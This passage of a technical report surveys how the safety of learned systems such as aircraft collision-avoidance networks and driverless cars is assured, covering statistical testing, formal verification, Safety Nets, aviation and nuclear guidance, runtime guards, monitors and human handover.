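Each software update also weakens the old evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict position that tests support a reliability claim only for the version that was tested. Zhao and colleagues offered a way to keep part of the evidence. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to satisfy the 90 percent assessor. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles. At 80 percent confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed, because the assessor no longer has direct grounds for believing that the car meets the engineering goal. The same figures apply to an unchanged car that moves to a new city.

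High confidence that an update does no harm is hard to justify for a learned model, because retrained copies with the same test score can behave differently under stress. It is easier to justify if the update leaves a separate safety subsystem unchanged and that subsystem prevents most of the harm. Levy and Perl would repeat the certification after every material update, which is practical for automated tests on stored images but not for road tests of hundreds of millions of miles.

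Some failure-rate limits are too strict for any practical test to verify. Aviation standards limit the failure probability of critical functions such as flight control to one in a billion per hour. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years for 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. Engineers who need a rate that low have to get part of their confidence from sources other than testing.

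## The view that safe behaviour must be proved

A test tries some of the inputs a system can receive, while formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover every input in a stated region. That includes inputs too rare to turn up in a test and inputs nobody would think to try. A statistical certificate always leaves some chance of failure, but if a proof is correct, the system never violates the proved requirement in that region. Proof could therefore help meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours.

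Aircraft collision avoidance is the most studied example. ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft, advises which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a huge table. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to replace an early version of the table, which cut the storage needed by a factor of 1,000.

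Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, simulated random encounters with these networks in batches of 1.5 million. When the two aircraft flew at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When they started at different heights, 100 batches contained about seven between them, so at least 93 batches had none. By the 3/*n* rule, an engineer who ran one of those batches could have claimed fewer than two near collisions per million encounters. The claim would have been true, but the dangerous situations still existed, and real traffic might produce them more often than a random sample does. Using a method that searches every situation, Bak and Tran usually found a dangerous one in less than a minute.

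### What a verifier proves

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states the general task. Engineers choose a set of inputs *X* and a set of unsafe outputs *S*, and the verifier has to show that

*for every input x in X, the output Φ(x) is not in S*

where *Φ* is the network. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive value unchanged and turn a negative one into zero.

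Suppose a car gets one recommended speed, *a*, from its map and another, *b*, from its camera. A tiny network with a single ReLU unit combines them:

*h = max(0, a − b)*

*output = a − h*

Let *a* be anywhere from 10 to 20 metres per second and *b* anywhere from 10 to 15. The simplest method, interval bounds, carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step. The difference *a* − *b* lies between 10 − 15 = −5 and 20 − 10 = 10. The ReLU unit replaces negative values with 0, so *h* lies between 0 and 10. The output, *a* − *h*, lies between 10 − 10 = 0 and 20 − 0 = 20. This proves that the network never recommends more than 20 metres per second for any of the infinitely many input pairs in these ranges.

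If the requirement is a maximum of 15, the network meets it, but interval bounds cannot prove this. Their upper limit of 20 comes from combining *a* = 20 with *h* = 0, which cannot occur together because *h* is at least 5 when *a* is 20. A verifier can prove the requirement by splitting the problem into two cases. If *a* is no greater than *b*, the unit gives zero and the output is *a*. If *a* is greater than *b*, *h* is *a* − *b* and the output is *b*. The output is therefore always the lower of the two speeds, which is at most 15 because *b* is.

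### Why exact checking becomes hard

Each ReLU unit that can be either on or off may double the number of cases to check, so *n* such units give up to 2ⁿ cases. For the 300 units in one ACAS Xu network, that number has 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance.

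Verifiers therefore avoid splitting where they can. A unit whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region is stable and needs no split. In the example, the unit would always be on if *a* were at least 15. Better bounds reveal more stable units, and zonotopes are a common way to get them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a centre plus a set of independent movements away from it. A zonotope records which movements two values share, so the *a* in *a* − (*a* − *b*) cancels and leaves exactly *b*.

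For large networks, verifiers are usually sound but incomplete. Any proof they return is valid, but they may return "unknown" even when the property holds.

Katz and colleagues made exact checking practical for the ACAS Xu networks. Their algorithm searches for an input that breaks the requirement and splits a unit into cases only when necessary. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished.

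### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verification has become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. These are some of the results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN:

| Task | Weights in each network | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
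|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Object recognition with a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Image classification with VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classification with small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of weights is evidently a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The properties of VGG-16, an older image classifier, concern small changes to the pixels of a given image, which leave most of the network's behaviour unaffected. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The organisers had also removed from that task the images that a simple method could verify, so the 77 undecided cases somewhat overstate the difficulty.

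Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. That result calls for caution because the task includes hardly any false properties that could expose an invalid proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, although most of these answers came from one unfinished tool with a known bug. Rounding is another problem, since many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the real network computes with rounded numbers. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs of their positive results, which would reduce the need to trust the tools.

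Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. One competition network sorts small photographs into ten categories and is meant to withstand a change of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every pixel. It classifies 57 percent of unaltered images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it withstands such changes on only 35 percent. For changes of 2 levels, a similar network classifies 84 percent of unaltered images correctly and provably withstands the changes on 66 percent.

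### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

Katz and colleagues checked properties that each concern a single piece of advice. But a pilot wants to know whether the aircraft will stay apart, which depends on a long series of turns and on how the aircraft respond, so Bak and Tran analysed the whole encounter.

They first rounded positions, headings and speeds to a grid, which made the number of inputs finite, so they could run each network on all of them. They then started from every near collision, defined as two aircraft at the same height within 500 feet of each other, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier situations in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the later one. If such a chain reached back beyond the system's range of about 11.5 miles, the aircraft could get from a normal start to a near collision while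 following the advice.

Many chains did, and when Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks, without rounding, the near collisions still happened. In one case, an aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it when the system issued an instruction to turn back.

The method also proved that the rounded version is safe in a narrower operating domain, where the aircraft with the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the other aircraft flies at any speed in any direction. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, however, the original networks allowed a near collision. The ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, so nearly all of the proven range is above the speeds the system is intended for.

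Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. The failures are more serious because they occur even under these ideal conditions, but the proof is weaker because a real intruder can turn.

### Safety Nets

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, used exhaustive checking to find all of a network's errors on a grid, rather than to prove that it makes none. They then stored the right answers alongside the network.

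They worked with two simplified, open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. HCAS advises on turns and VCAS on climbing and descending. Each comes with a table that gives the correct advice at every point on a grid of situations. The researchers trained networks on the whole table, with no test set, because the networks only had to memorise the table, not generalise from it. They then ran each network on every grid point and compared its advice with the table's. Wherever the two differed, they saved the correct advice in a list of exceptions.

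In use, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks for that point in the list. If the point is there, the system gives the stored advice; otherwise it runs the network. The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point, however poor the network is, and a better network only shortens the list.

| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
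| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The percentages imply roughly 7,500 exceptions for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. On an ordinary processor, the systems took about 20 and 46 millionths of a second to give advice, which ACAS X needs to do only once per second.

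Christensen and colleagues compared the Safety Nets' memory use with the 4 GiB or more that a table for ACAS X would need, which is too much for current aircraft computers. One recent flight computer has 512 MB. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than ACAS X. A plain list with one byte of advice per grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets take, so any memory saving would have to come at full scale. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion grid points. They present their results as a demonstration of the method and expect a full-scale Safety Net to be considerably larger.

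The guarantee also applies only to grid points. The HCAS grid has steps of 9 degrees for angles and up to 8,000 feet for distance, and both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. The original tables interpolate between neighbouring points, whereas the Safety Net returns the advice for the nearest point. Nobody has proved that this advice is right for situations between grid points. An earlier version of the method proved agreement across whole regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to conflict.

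The biggest restriction of a Safety Net is that it needs a complete table of correct answers, and engineers usually train a model because they have no such table.

### Aviation guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out what it expects of learned systems in a series of concept papers. Issue 02, from 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. Christensen and colleagues argue that Safety Nets fully or partly meet eleven of its objectives, and they single out LM-04, LM-10 and IMP-11. LM-04 calls for a numerical bound on how much worse the model may do in use than in training. EASA acknowledges that bounds from statistical theory are often too loose for large networks. The researchers argue that with a Safety Net this gap is exactly zero on the grid. LM-10 and IMP-11 require developers to check the trained model, and then the version installed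 in the aircraft, against its requirements. For a Safety Net, the requirement is the table, and developers check every entry in it.

This is the researchers' reading of the objectives, and the guidance is still changing. In 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03 and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation that does not require a person to be present. It also splits LM-04 into one bound to give before testing and another to verify afterwards. Christensen and colleagues claim that Safety Nets satisfy the second, but that the first is still subject to the weakness of statistical bounds.

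EASA is also preparing formal rules. It opened a consultation on its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, as AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal gives technical guidance in line with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply that guidance to each area of aviation. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is writing an industry standard, AS6983, which in 2026 Christensen and colleagues still described as forthcoming.

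### Images and text

Engineers can state a requirement for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds, but not for a pedestrian detector, whose inputs are pixels. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that safety requirements generally concern objects and their movements, not pixels.

Verifiers of image models usually prove a narrower property called local robustness. They take one image that the model classifies correctly and show that no small change to its pixels alters the answer. This rules out some failures from sensor noise, but the proof does not extend to the next image. The changes it covers can also be tiny. In the moving-camera task, typical checks cover a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, much less than a car's camera moves between two frames.

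Text has no natural measure of a small change, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten pieces. No formal rule, such as a grammar, describes the permitted texts in free conversation, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a proof about every input is feasible only with such a rule.

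Another VNN-COMP task shows how researchers work around this. A language model converts each sentence into a vector, which the task represents with 30 numbers, and a small network classifies the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. Researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box around their vectors and check whether the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The best tools proved that it does for 418 boxes and found violations in 662. But a violation may lie at a point that matches no real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the vectors.

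Proofs about language models themselves so far cover only small parts of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified properties of attention, the mechanism that relates words to each other, in the first two layers of GPT-2. That model dates from 2019 and has 124 million weights, far fewer than current models have.

### Wrong specifications and false assumptions

A proof shows only that a model meets its specification. If the table behind a Safety Net gave bad advice, the Safety Net would give the same advice. Uber's software, even if proved to follow its design, would still have lacked a rule for jaywalking pedestrians. Proof is therefore a remedy for performance insufficiencies, but it can expose a specification insufficiency only if engineers check the design against a broader requirement, as Bak and Tran did when they asked whether the aircraft stay apart.

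A proof also depends on its assumptions about the world. A proof that assumes a car can brake at 7 metres per second squared does not apply on ice. Tests on real roads, by contrast, would probably include some ice.

### Small functions and symbolic descriptions

Supporters of proof can reply that many safety-critical decisions do not need millions of inputs. VNN-COMP 2026 included a task on the stability of a controller for a simulated quadrotor drone, with six inputs. The two best tools settled all 80 checks, proving 68 and finding violations in 12. They also settled all 12 checks in a task on networks that certify whether a control system will stay within safe limits. If designers keep the part that makes the final decision small, they can prove properties of it even when the rest of the system is too large to verify.

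Some researchers try to extend the same approach to camera images. In one VNN-COMP task, a second network generates images of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one for the vehicle's distance and four that vary the surroundings. The requirement is then easy to write: the tested network's distance estimate must be close to the distance used to generate the image. The best tools proved that the requirement held in 8 of the 21 cases and found violations in 12. These proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce, so their value depends on how closely those images resemble real camera images.

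Zheng and colleagues propose proving safe behaviour from a symbolic description of the scene rather than from the image. The learned perception model produces this description, which lists the objects with their positions, movements and uncertainties. A contract states how accurate the description must be and in what conditions, and requires the model to report "unknown" when it cannot meet those terms. Engineers then verify the planning software against the description, using concepts such as "pedestrian" and "distance" that they can define.

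Suppose engineers prove that a car always keeps its distance as long as its description of the surroundings omits nobody and places everyone within a metre of their true position. If the car's brakes and the other road users also behave as the proof assumes, the car can break the rule only when the description fails to meet those conditions. If that happens on one trip in 100,000, the car breaks the rule on at most that share of trips. Zheng and colleagues accept that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions will cause errors in the description, and that better perception alone cannot remove them all. Engineers must still measure how often these errors occur, so the guarantee for the whole car can be no stronger than their tests of its perception.

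## The view that failures must be expected and contained

A proof about a car's planning software holds only while perception is accurate enough, and nobody can yet prove that it is. Some researchers therefore assume that the learned model will sometimes be wrong, and design the rest of the system so that the model's errors do little harm. A household fuse similarly limits harm by cutting the current, whichever appliance has failed.

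Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, make the most developed case for this view. Aircraft makers mainly try to keep faults out of critical software, which requires a near-complete understanding of how it works. Bloomfield and Rushby think such an understanding is currently infeasible for learned models, and testing alone cannot replace it when failures must be extremely rare. They would instead surround the model with simpler parts, which they call guards, and trust the model as little as possible.

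A guard can contain a failure without identifying its cause. For example, a guard that brakes for any solid object ahead works the same way whether the planner's error came from fog, a shortcut or a wrong weight in its score, so it also covers causes that no engineer has thought of. Developers can retrain the model without redoing the safety argument for the guard, provided that the new version does not trigger the guard much more often. Bloomfield and Rushby still want better models, because guards that use learned perception depend on them.

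### Switching to a simpler controller

The standard design is Simplex, which Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, trace to a 2001 paper by Sha. A complex, unverified controller runs the system most of the time, while a simpler, verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simpler controller when the system nears the edge of a safe region, which contains only situations from which that controller can still prevent harm.

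Suppose a learned planner is driving at 20 metres per second (45 mph), and the fallback controller can only brake in a straight line. Up to half a second may pass before the next check takes effect, and in that time the planner might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. If the brakes then deliver 6 metres per second squared, the car needs this distance to stop:

*20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² + 21² ÷ (2 × 6) = 47 metres*

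The first two terms give the distance travelled in the half second, during which the speed rises to 21 metres per second, and the last gives the braking distance. With a margin of 5 metres, the module must switch once a stationary object is within 52 metres. If the object is 60 metres away, the planner keeps control regardless of its planned action.

The check prevents any planning error from causing a collision with a stationary object ahead, as long as the distance measurement and the assumed braking deceleration are right. On a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, the switch has to happen about 89 metres from the object, so a guard set for a dry road would act 37 metres too late. The check also doesn't protect against a vehicle approaching from the side.

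Guards work best when they need no learned parts. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can measure its position, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary.

A car's guard has to detect what is around the car, which is much harder. If it uses the same list of objects as the planner and a pedestrian is missing from that list, neither will respond to the pedestrian. The guard could instead have its own sensors and a simpler description of the scene that puts a large safety box around every object without classifying it. That would avoid the problem the Tempe car had when its classifications kept changing. Bloomfield and Rushby think simpler perception might be more trustworthy but admit that this is hard to demonstrate. Conventional emergency braking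 is easier to verify but covers fewer situations. They cite American Automobile Association tests in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections.

### Layers of protection in nuclear power

A car that braked hard whenever a crude guard detected something would be unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. Nuclear power stations use layered systems to reduce a similar problem. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it within a safe range without stopping it. If the plant still exceeds its safety limits, a shutdown system stops the reactor. The safety guarantee depends on the shutdown system, while the other layers reduce how often the plant has to go through a disruptive and expensive shutdown.

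Suppose, using invented figures, that the control system makes a dangerous error once in 100 hours and the limitation system corrects 99 percent of these errors. The shutdown system then has to act once in 10,000 hours. If it fails on one demand in 10,000, the plant is unprotected once in 100 million hours. An assessor who assumed that the limitation system corrected nothing would still calculate that the plant is unprotected only once in a million hours. But the errors that get past the limitation system may be unusually difficult ones, so the shutdown system's failure rate has to hold for those as well as for typical test cases.

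Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement for cars, with a learned driving system, a separate learned safety system and a conventional emergency backup. The driving system might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The backup would detect only an obstruction and brake hard. The safety system would also treat the object as an obstruction, but it could change lanes earlier and make the hard braking unnecessary.

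Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultant's report commissioned by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), takes a similar approach, though it is not ONR policy. It describes several ways to justify an AI component that will sometimes fail. A developer can argue that its failures cause no hazard, that other equipment or people prevent the hazard, or that the component removes greater risks than it adds. In each case the developer must also show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

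Failures are easiest to tolerate when conventional equipment limits what the AI can do. If a mechanical stop keeps a valve from opening too far, and every position up to the stop is safe, the developer doesn't have to prove that the AI chooses the right position. Adelard points out that a random number generator would be just as safe, so the developer still has to show that the AI is worth using. Engineers can also check an AI's proposals before acting on them. An AI that designs components can be wrong most of the time if a conventional simulation reliably picks out a good design.

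Adelard expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where it has no bearing on safety or where outside constraints, such as walls around a robot, limit its behaviour. ONR's (2026) companion route map compares the risk of a deployment with the AI's autonomy and with the consequences of failure. ONR has also begun to try out its approach. In May it reported on a seven-month project with industry on computer vision and data classification in nuclear installations (ONR, 2026).

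### Restricting the operating domain

Operators can also keep a system away from its known triggering conditions, as Waymo tried to do with flooded roads. If weather controls keep a fleet off nine in ten of the flooded roads it would otherwise encounter, and the remaining floods are no worse than the others, the expected harm from flooding falls by about 90 percent with no change to the model.

The system still needs a way to detect whether it is inside its domain. Adelard notes that developers often describe the domain in general terms, such as certain lighting conditions, and that it may be infeasible to decide automatically whether a given image meets the description. Developers can choose a narrower domain that a simple sensor can check, or change the surroundings, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its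 own isolated track, where it would no longer need sophisticated perception. At the extreme, an operator could allow only inputs that engineers have already tested, but that would give up most of the benefit of a model that can handle new cases.

Bloomfield and Rushby also propose dividing the domain into small parts, each with its own guard. In dense traffic the guard might combine forward radar with emergency braking. On a motorway it might use longer-range cameras with conventional software, and respond by slowing the car. Each guard then has an easier task and should cause fewer false alarms, but the car must reliably detect which part of the domain it is in.

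### Diverse driving systems

A car could carry several complete driving systems instead of one simple guard, and use whichever is performing best. This helps only if the systems fail on different inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible test can establish that the systems' failures are independent, because some situations are hard for any system. In one San Francisco accident, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event.

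Fu and colleagues looked for evidence that different systems at least have different weaknesses. They ran three systems, Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot, through the same simulated traffic at a crossroads and found 42 wrong outputs:

| Wrong output | Apollo | Autoware.Auto | openpilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Ghost object | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong position, orientation or size | 2 | 1 | 0 |
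| Wrong predicted path | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The totals do not rank the three systems fairly, because their developers intended them for different uses (city driving, parking and motorways) and only Apollo displayed predicted paths. Apollo performed best overall, but it detected one fast cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path. Autoware.Auto had tracked the same cyclist from the edge of the crossroads. Apollo also overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead that Autoware.Auto measured correctly.

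These cases support the idea that a weaker system can sometimes make up for a stronger one's failures, but they do not show that switching between systems would make a car safer. A script drove the simulated car, so the three systems' decisions did not affect what it encountered next. The researchers ran the systems one after another in 11 scenarios, all in clear weather.

A car with several systems also has to choose between their plans, and a majority vote can pick the wrong one. In an example from Fu and colleagues, one system plans to stop for a child in the road while the other two plan to continue. Fu and colleagues propose checking every plan against every system's account of the surroundings, which makes nine checks for three systems. A plan that would hit the child according to any of these accounts gets a high risk score. The method also tolerates harmless disagreements, such as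 whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right. But if one system detects an object that isn't there, all three plans could look dangerous, and if no system detects the child, none of the nine checks will reveal the danger.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A stopping-distance check depends on a physical measurement, but many errors don't show up in such a measurement. For those errors, a fallback is useful only if the system can detect when its model is unreliable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a monitor can check: whether conditions are within the operating domain, whether the input resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to get this particular input wrong.

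Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a rough substitute for detecting errors. For example, a model that finds the runway in camera images during landing may receive an image unlike anything in its training set, even when the weather is within limits. The model may still locate the runway correctly in that image, and it may make a mistake on one that looks familiar.

In a common form of out-of-distribution detection, engineers record the values inside a network as it processes familiar inputs. A detector then measures how far the values for each new input lie from the recorded ones and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that 5 percent of familiar inputs trigger an alarm, but they do not know what share of unfamiliar inputs will do so, because that depends on which ones the network receives.

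In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined when a detector of unfamiliar inputs can be relied on if it was trained only on familiar data. They call the task learnable if some training method approaches the best possible detector as the training set grows, no matter which unfamiliar inputs arrive from a given range. They proved that this can be impossible when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap.

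Suppose a detector must reject unfamiliar images, and that 10 percent of familiar images are hazy, as are all unfamiliar ones. If the detector accepts hazy images, it misses every unfamiliar input. If it rejects them, it raises a false alarm on a tenth of the familiar ones. When 1 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, accepting hazy images gives an error rate of 1 percent and rejecting them gives 9.9 percent. When half are unfamiliar, accepting gives 50 percent and rejecting gives 5 percent. The training data are the same in both situations, so the detector cannot learn from them which rule to use.

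Keeping the two groups apart does not always help. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors built from standard fully connected networks, the task is learnable in this separated case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that condition, but there are far too many for a training set to cover. A follow-up, *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025), found that several, but not all, of the impossible cases become possible under a weaker definition of learnability.

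These theorems rule out a universal detector but not useful ones. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. This is consistent with the good results Manchingal and colleagues reported for distinguishing photographs of everyday objects from pictures of house numbers. A detector in a car needs to pick up subtler differences, such as a pedestrian's unusual costume. Adelard concluded that nuclear operators should not rely heavily on such detectors at present and should work out in the hazard analysis what happens when a detector fails.

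### Conformal prediction

Engineers can also attach an error margin to each output. Conformal prediction does this for any model by replacing a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the correct answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose a model estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance 90 percent of the time. They run the model on 19 held-out cases with known distances and sort the errors by size. Since 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18, they take the 18th smallest error as the margin. If that error is 2.4 metres, an estimate of 60 metres becomes a range from 57.6 to 62.4 metres, and a cautious stopping-distance check would use 57.6.

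If the next case comes from the same mix as the 19 held-out cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th smallest held-out error is therefore 18 in 20, or 90 percent. This holds regardless of how the model works or how its errors are distributed.

The 90 percent is an average over all cases. Suppose 95 percent of cases are in clear weather, where the range is right 94 percent of the time, and 5 percent are in fog, where it is right only 14 percent of the time. The average is 0.95 × 94 + 0.05 × 14, or 90 percent. If the car moves to a place with fog 40 percent of the time, the range will be right in only 62 percent of cases. This does not contradict the method's guarantee, which applies only when new cases come from the same mix as the old ones.

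Engineers can calculate a separate, wider margin for fog, but only if they have enough foggy examples and the car can detect fog. Manchingal and colleagues similarly criticize conformal prediction for mainly capturing randomness in the outcomes rather than gaps in what the model has learned. The average is also taken over possible sets of held-out cases, so with only 19 cases, the true rate for a particular margin can easily be six or seven percentage points off.

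### Recent tests of monitors

Monitors that rely on the model's own confidence can miss some failures. *TRIM* (2026), on monitoring detectors that use laser-scanner data, points out that when a detector misses an object, it may produce no detection to which it could assign a low confidence. The detector may also be highly confident in a wrong answer. Calibration reduces this overconfidence but doesn't help with missed objects.

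A monitor can catch perception failures by looking for changes that make no physical sense. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes FAME, a monitor that tracks objects over time. In one case, FAME raised an alarm when a nearby pedestrian vanished from the perception output without having left the area. It caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception system itself did not signal. With so few cases, the share it misses could still be as high as 19 percent at 95 percent confidence.

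In both of the failures the monitor missed, the network had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the output still contained an object. *Taming Silent Failures* attributes the misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but the pedestrian is in the same danger either way. A guard that keeps clear of every solid object would handle a standing pedestrian correctly, but it might not account for a pedestrian classified as a statue starting to walk.

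Monitors have done worse at judging driving plans. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) concerns driving models that write out their reasoning before they produce a path. Existing safety monitors, which ignore that reasoning, flagged between zero and four of the nine unsafe plans in one set and at most four of the 15 in another. Monitors that used a language model to check the path against the stated reasoning caught most of the unsafe plans where the two conflicted, but they also raised many false alarms. They are not designed to catch a plan that follows from bad reasoning.

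Even a perfect warning helps only if the system responds well to it. *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?* (Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a driving simulator. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind other vehicles, as fast as possible without a collision. They sometimes removed vehicles from an agent's view. One agent received no warning, while another received exact information about which vehicles were missing.

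An agent trained only with correct perception always crashed when a vehicle ahead disappeared from its view. The uninformed agent, trained with faulty perception but no warnings, learned to drive defensively. The informed agent, which did receive warnings, adapted more closely to the situation. In tests that mixed all the conditions, it braked in 57 percent of its actions, compared with 70 percent for the uninformed agent, and kept an average gap of 29 metres, compared with 38. But it completed only 33 percent of these runs, while the uninformed agent completed 58 percent, and its completion rate was also lower in every other condition.

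Grabowsky and colleagues emphasise the informed agent's speed and adaptability, but the completion rates suggest that it used the information to take more risk than it could handle. It also scored lower than the uninformed agent in the mixed tests. An agent can in principle learn to ignore extra information, so the informed agent had evidently not learned the best way to use the warnings. The researchers compared only one selected agent from each kind of training, and others might have behaved differently. Still, the informed agent did worse even though the task was simple and the warnings were perfect, which is a reason to connect a warning to a fixed, tested response rather than let a learned planner work out how to use it.

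### False alarms

A monitor in a car that makes ten checks per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If one check in 100,000 produces a false alarm, the car will have a false alarm about every three hours. If the car needs the monitor once in 1,000 hours, there will be about 360 false alarms for each true one. Uber built a one-second braking delay into its Tempe car because it feared such false alarms.

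FAME raised no false alarms in normal test runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 percent, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, it would interrupt about one normal run in 28. Engineers can require an alarm to persist before the car reacts, to filter out brief false alarms, but at 20 metres per second the car travels 10 metres during every half second of waiting.

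Supporters of containment want alarms to be less disruptive as well as less frequent. The middle layer of the nuclear design responds gently and early, so the crude backup rarely has to act. Switching to another driving system, as Fu and colleagues propose, lets the car continue instead of stopping. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the layers affect each other. The main planner may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre because it would set off the backup.

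Frequent stops can also endanger other people. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services. According to Adelard, the underlying trade-off is that tighter limits make an AI easier to monitor but less useful.

### Handover to people

If no conventional system can do the AI's job, the fallback is often a person. Fu and colleagues warn that a driver may not have enough time to take over. At 20 metres per second, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and act travels 100 metres in that time, nearly twice the distance at which the simple guard had to start braking. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before the crash.

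Experience with a reliable system can make this worse, because people come to trust it in situations it handles badly. Frequent false alarms reduce trust, and operators may then ignore a real one. Adelard also notes that after noticing a problem, a person may have to confirm that there is an error and find its cause before correcting it. A model that cannot explain its output gives little help with this.

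The best reply is to involve people where they have time to think. Adelard considers it most realistic for nuclear operators to have a person approve the AI's key decisions, but acknowledges that this may not suit systems that have to decide quickly. In a car, an automatic fallback should first make the situation safe, and then a person can decide what to do next. For a stopping-distance guard, that means braking to a halt. But stopping in the lane may itself be dangerous on a motorway or a flooding road, and finding a better place requires some of the same perception that may just have failed.

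## Whether good test results carry over to unfamiliar conditions

All four approaches rely on test results at some point. Even engineers who surround a model with guards have to estimate how often the guards will need to act. Engineers can test only in conditions that have been recorded or can be arranged, and the model is later used in others. A test therefore supports a safety claim only if performance in the test predicts performance in use. Some large experiments suggest that it often does, but others have found models that scored well and then failed at a new hospital or in a stronger storm.

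### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

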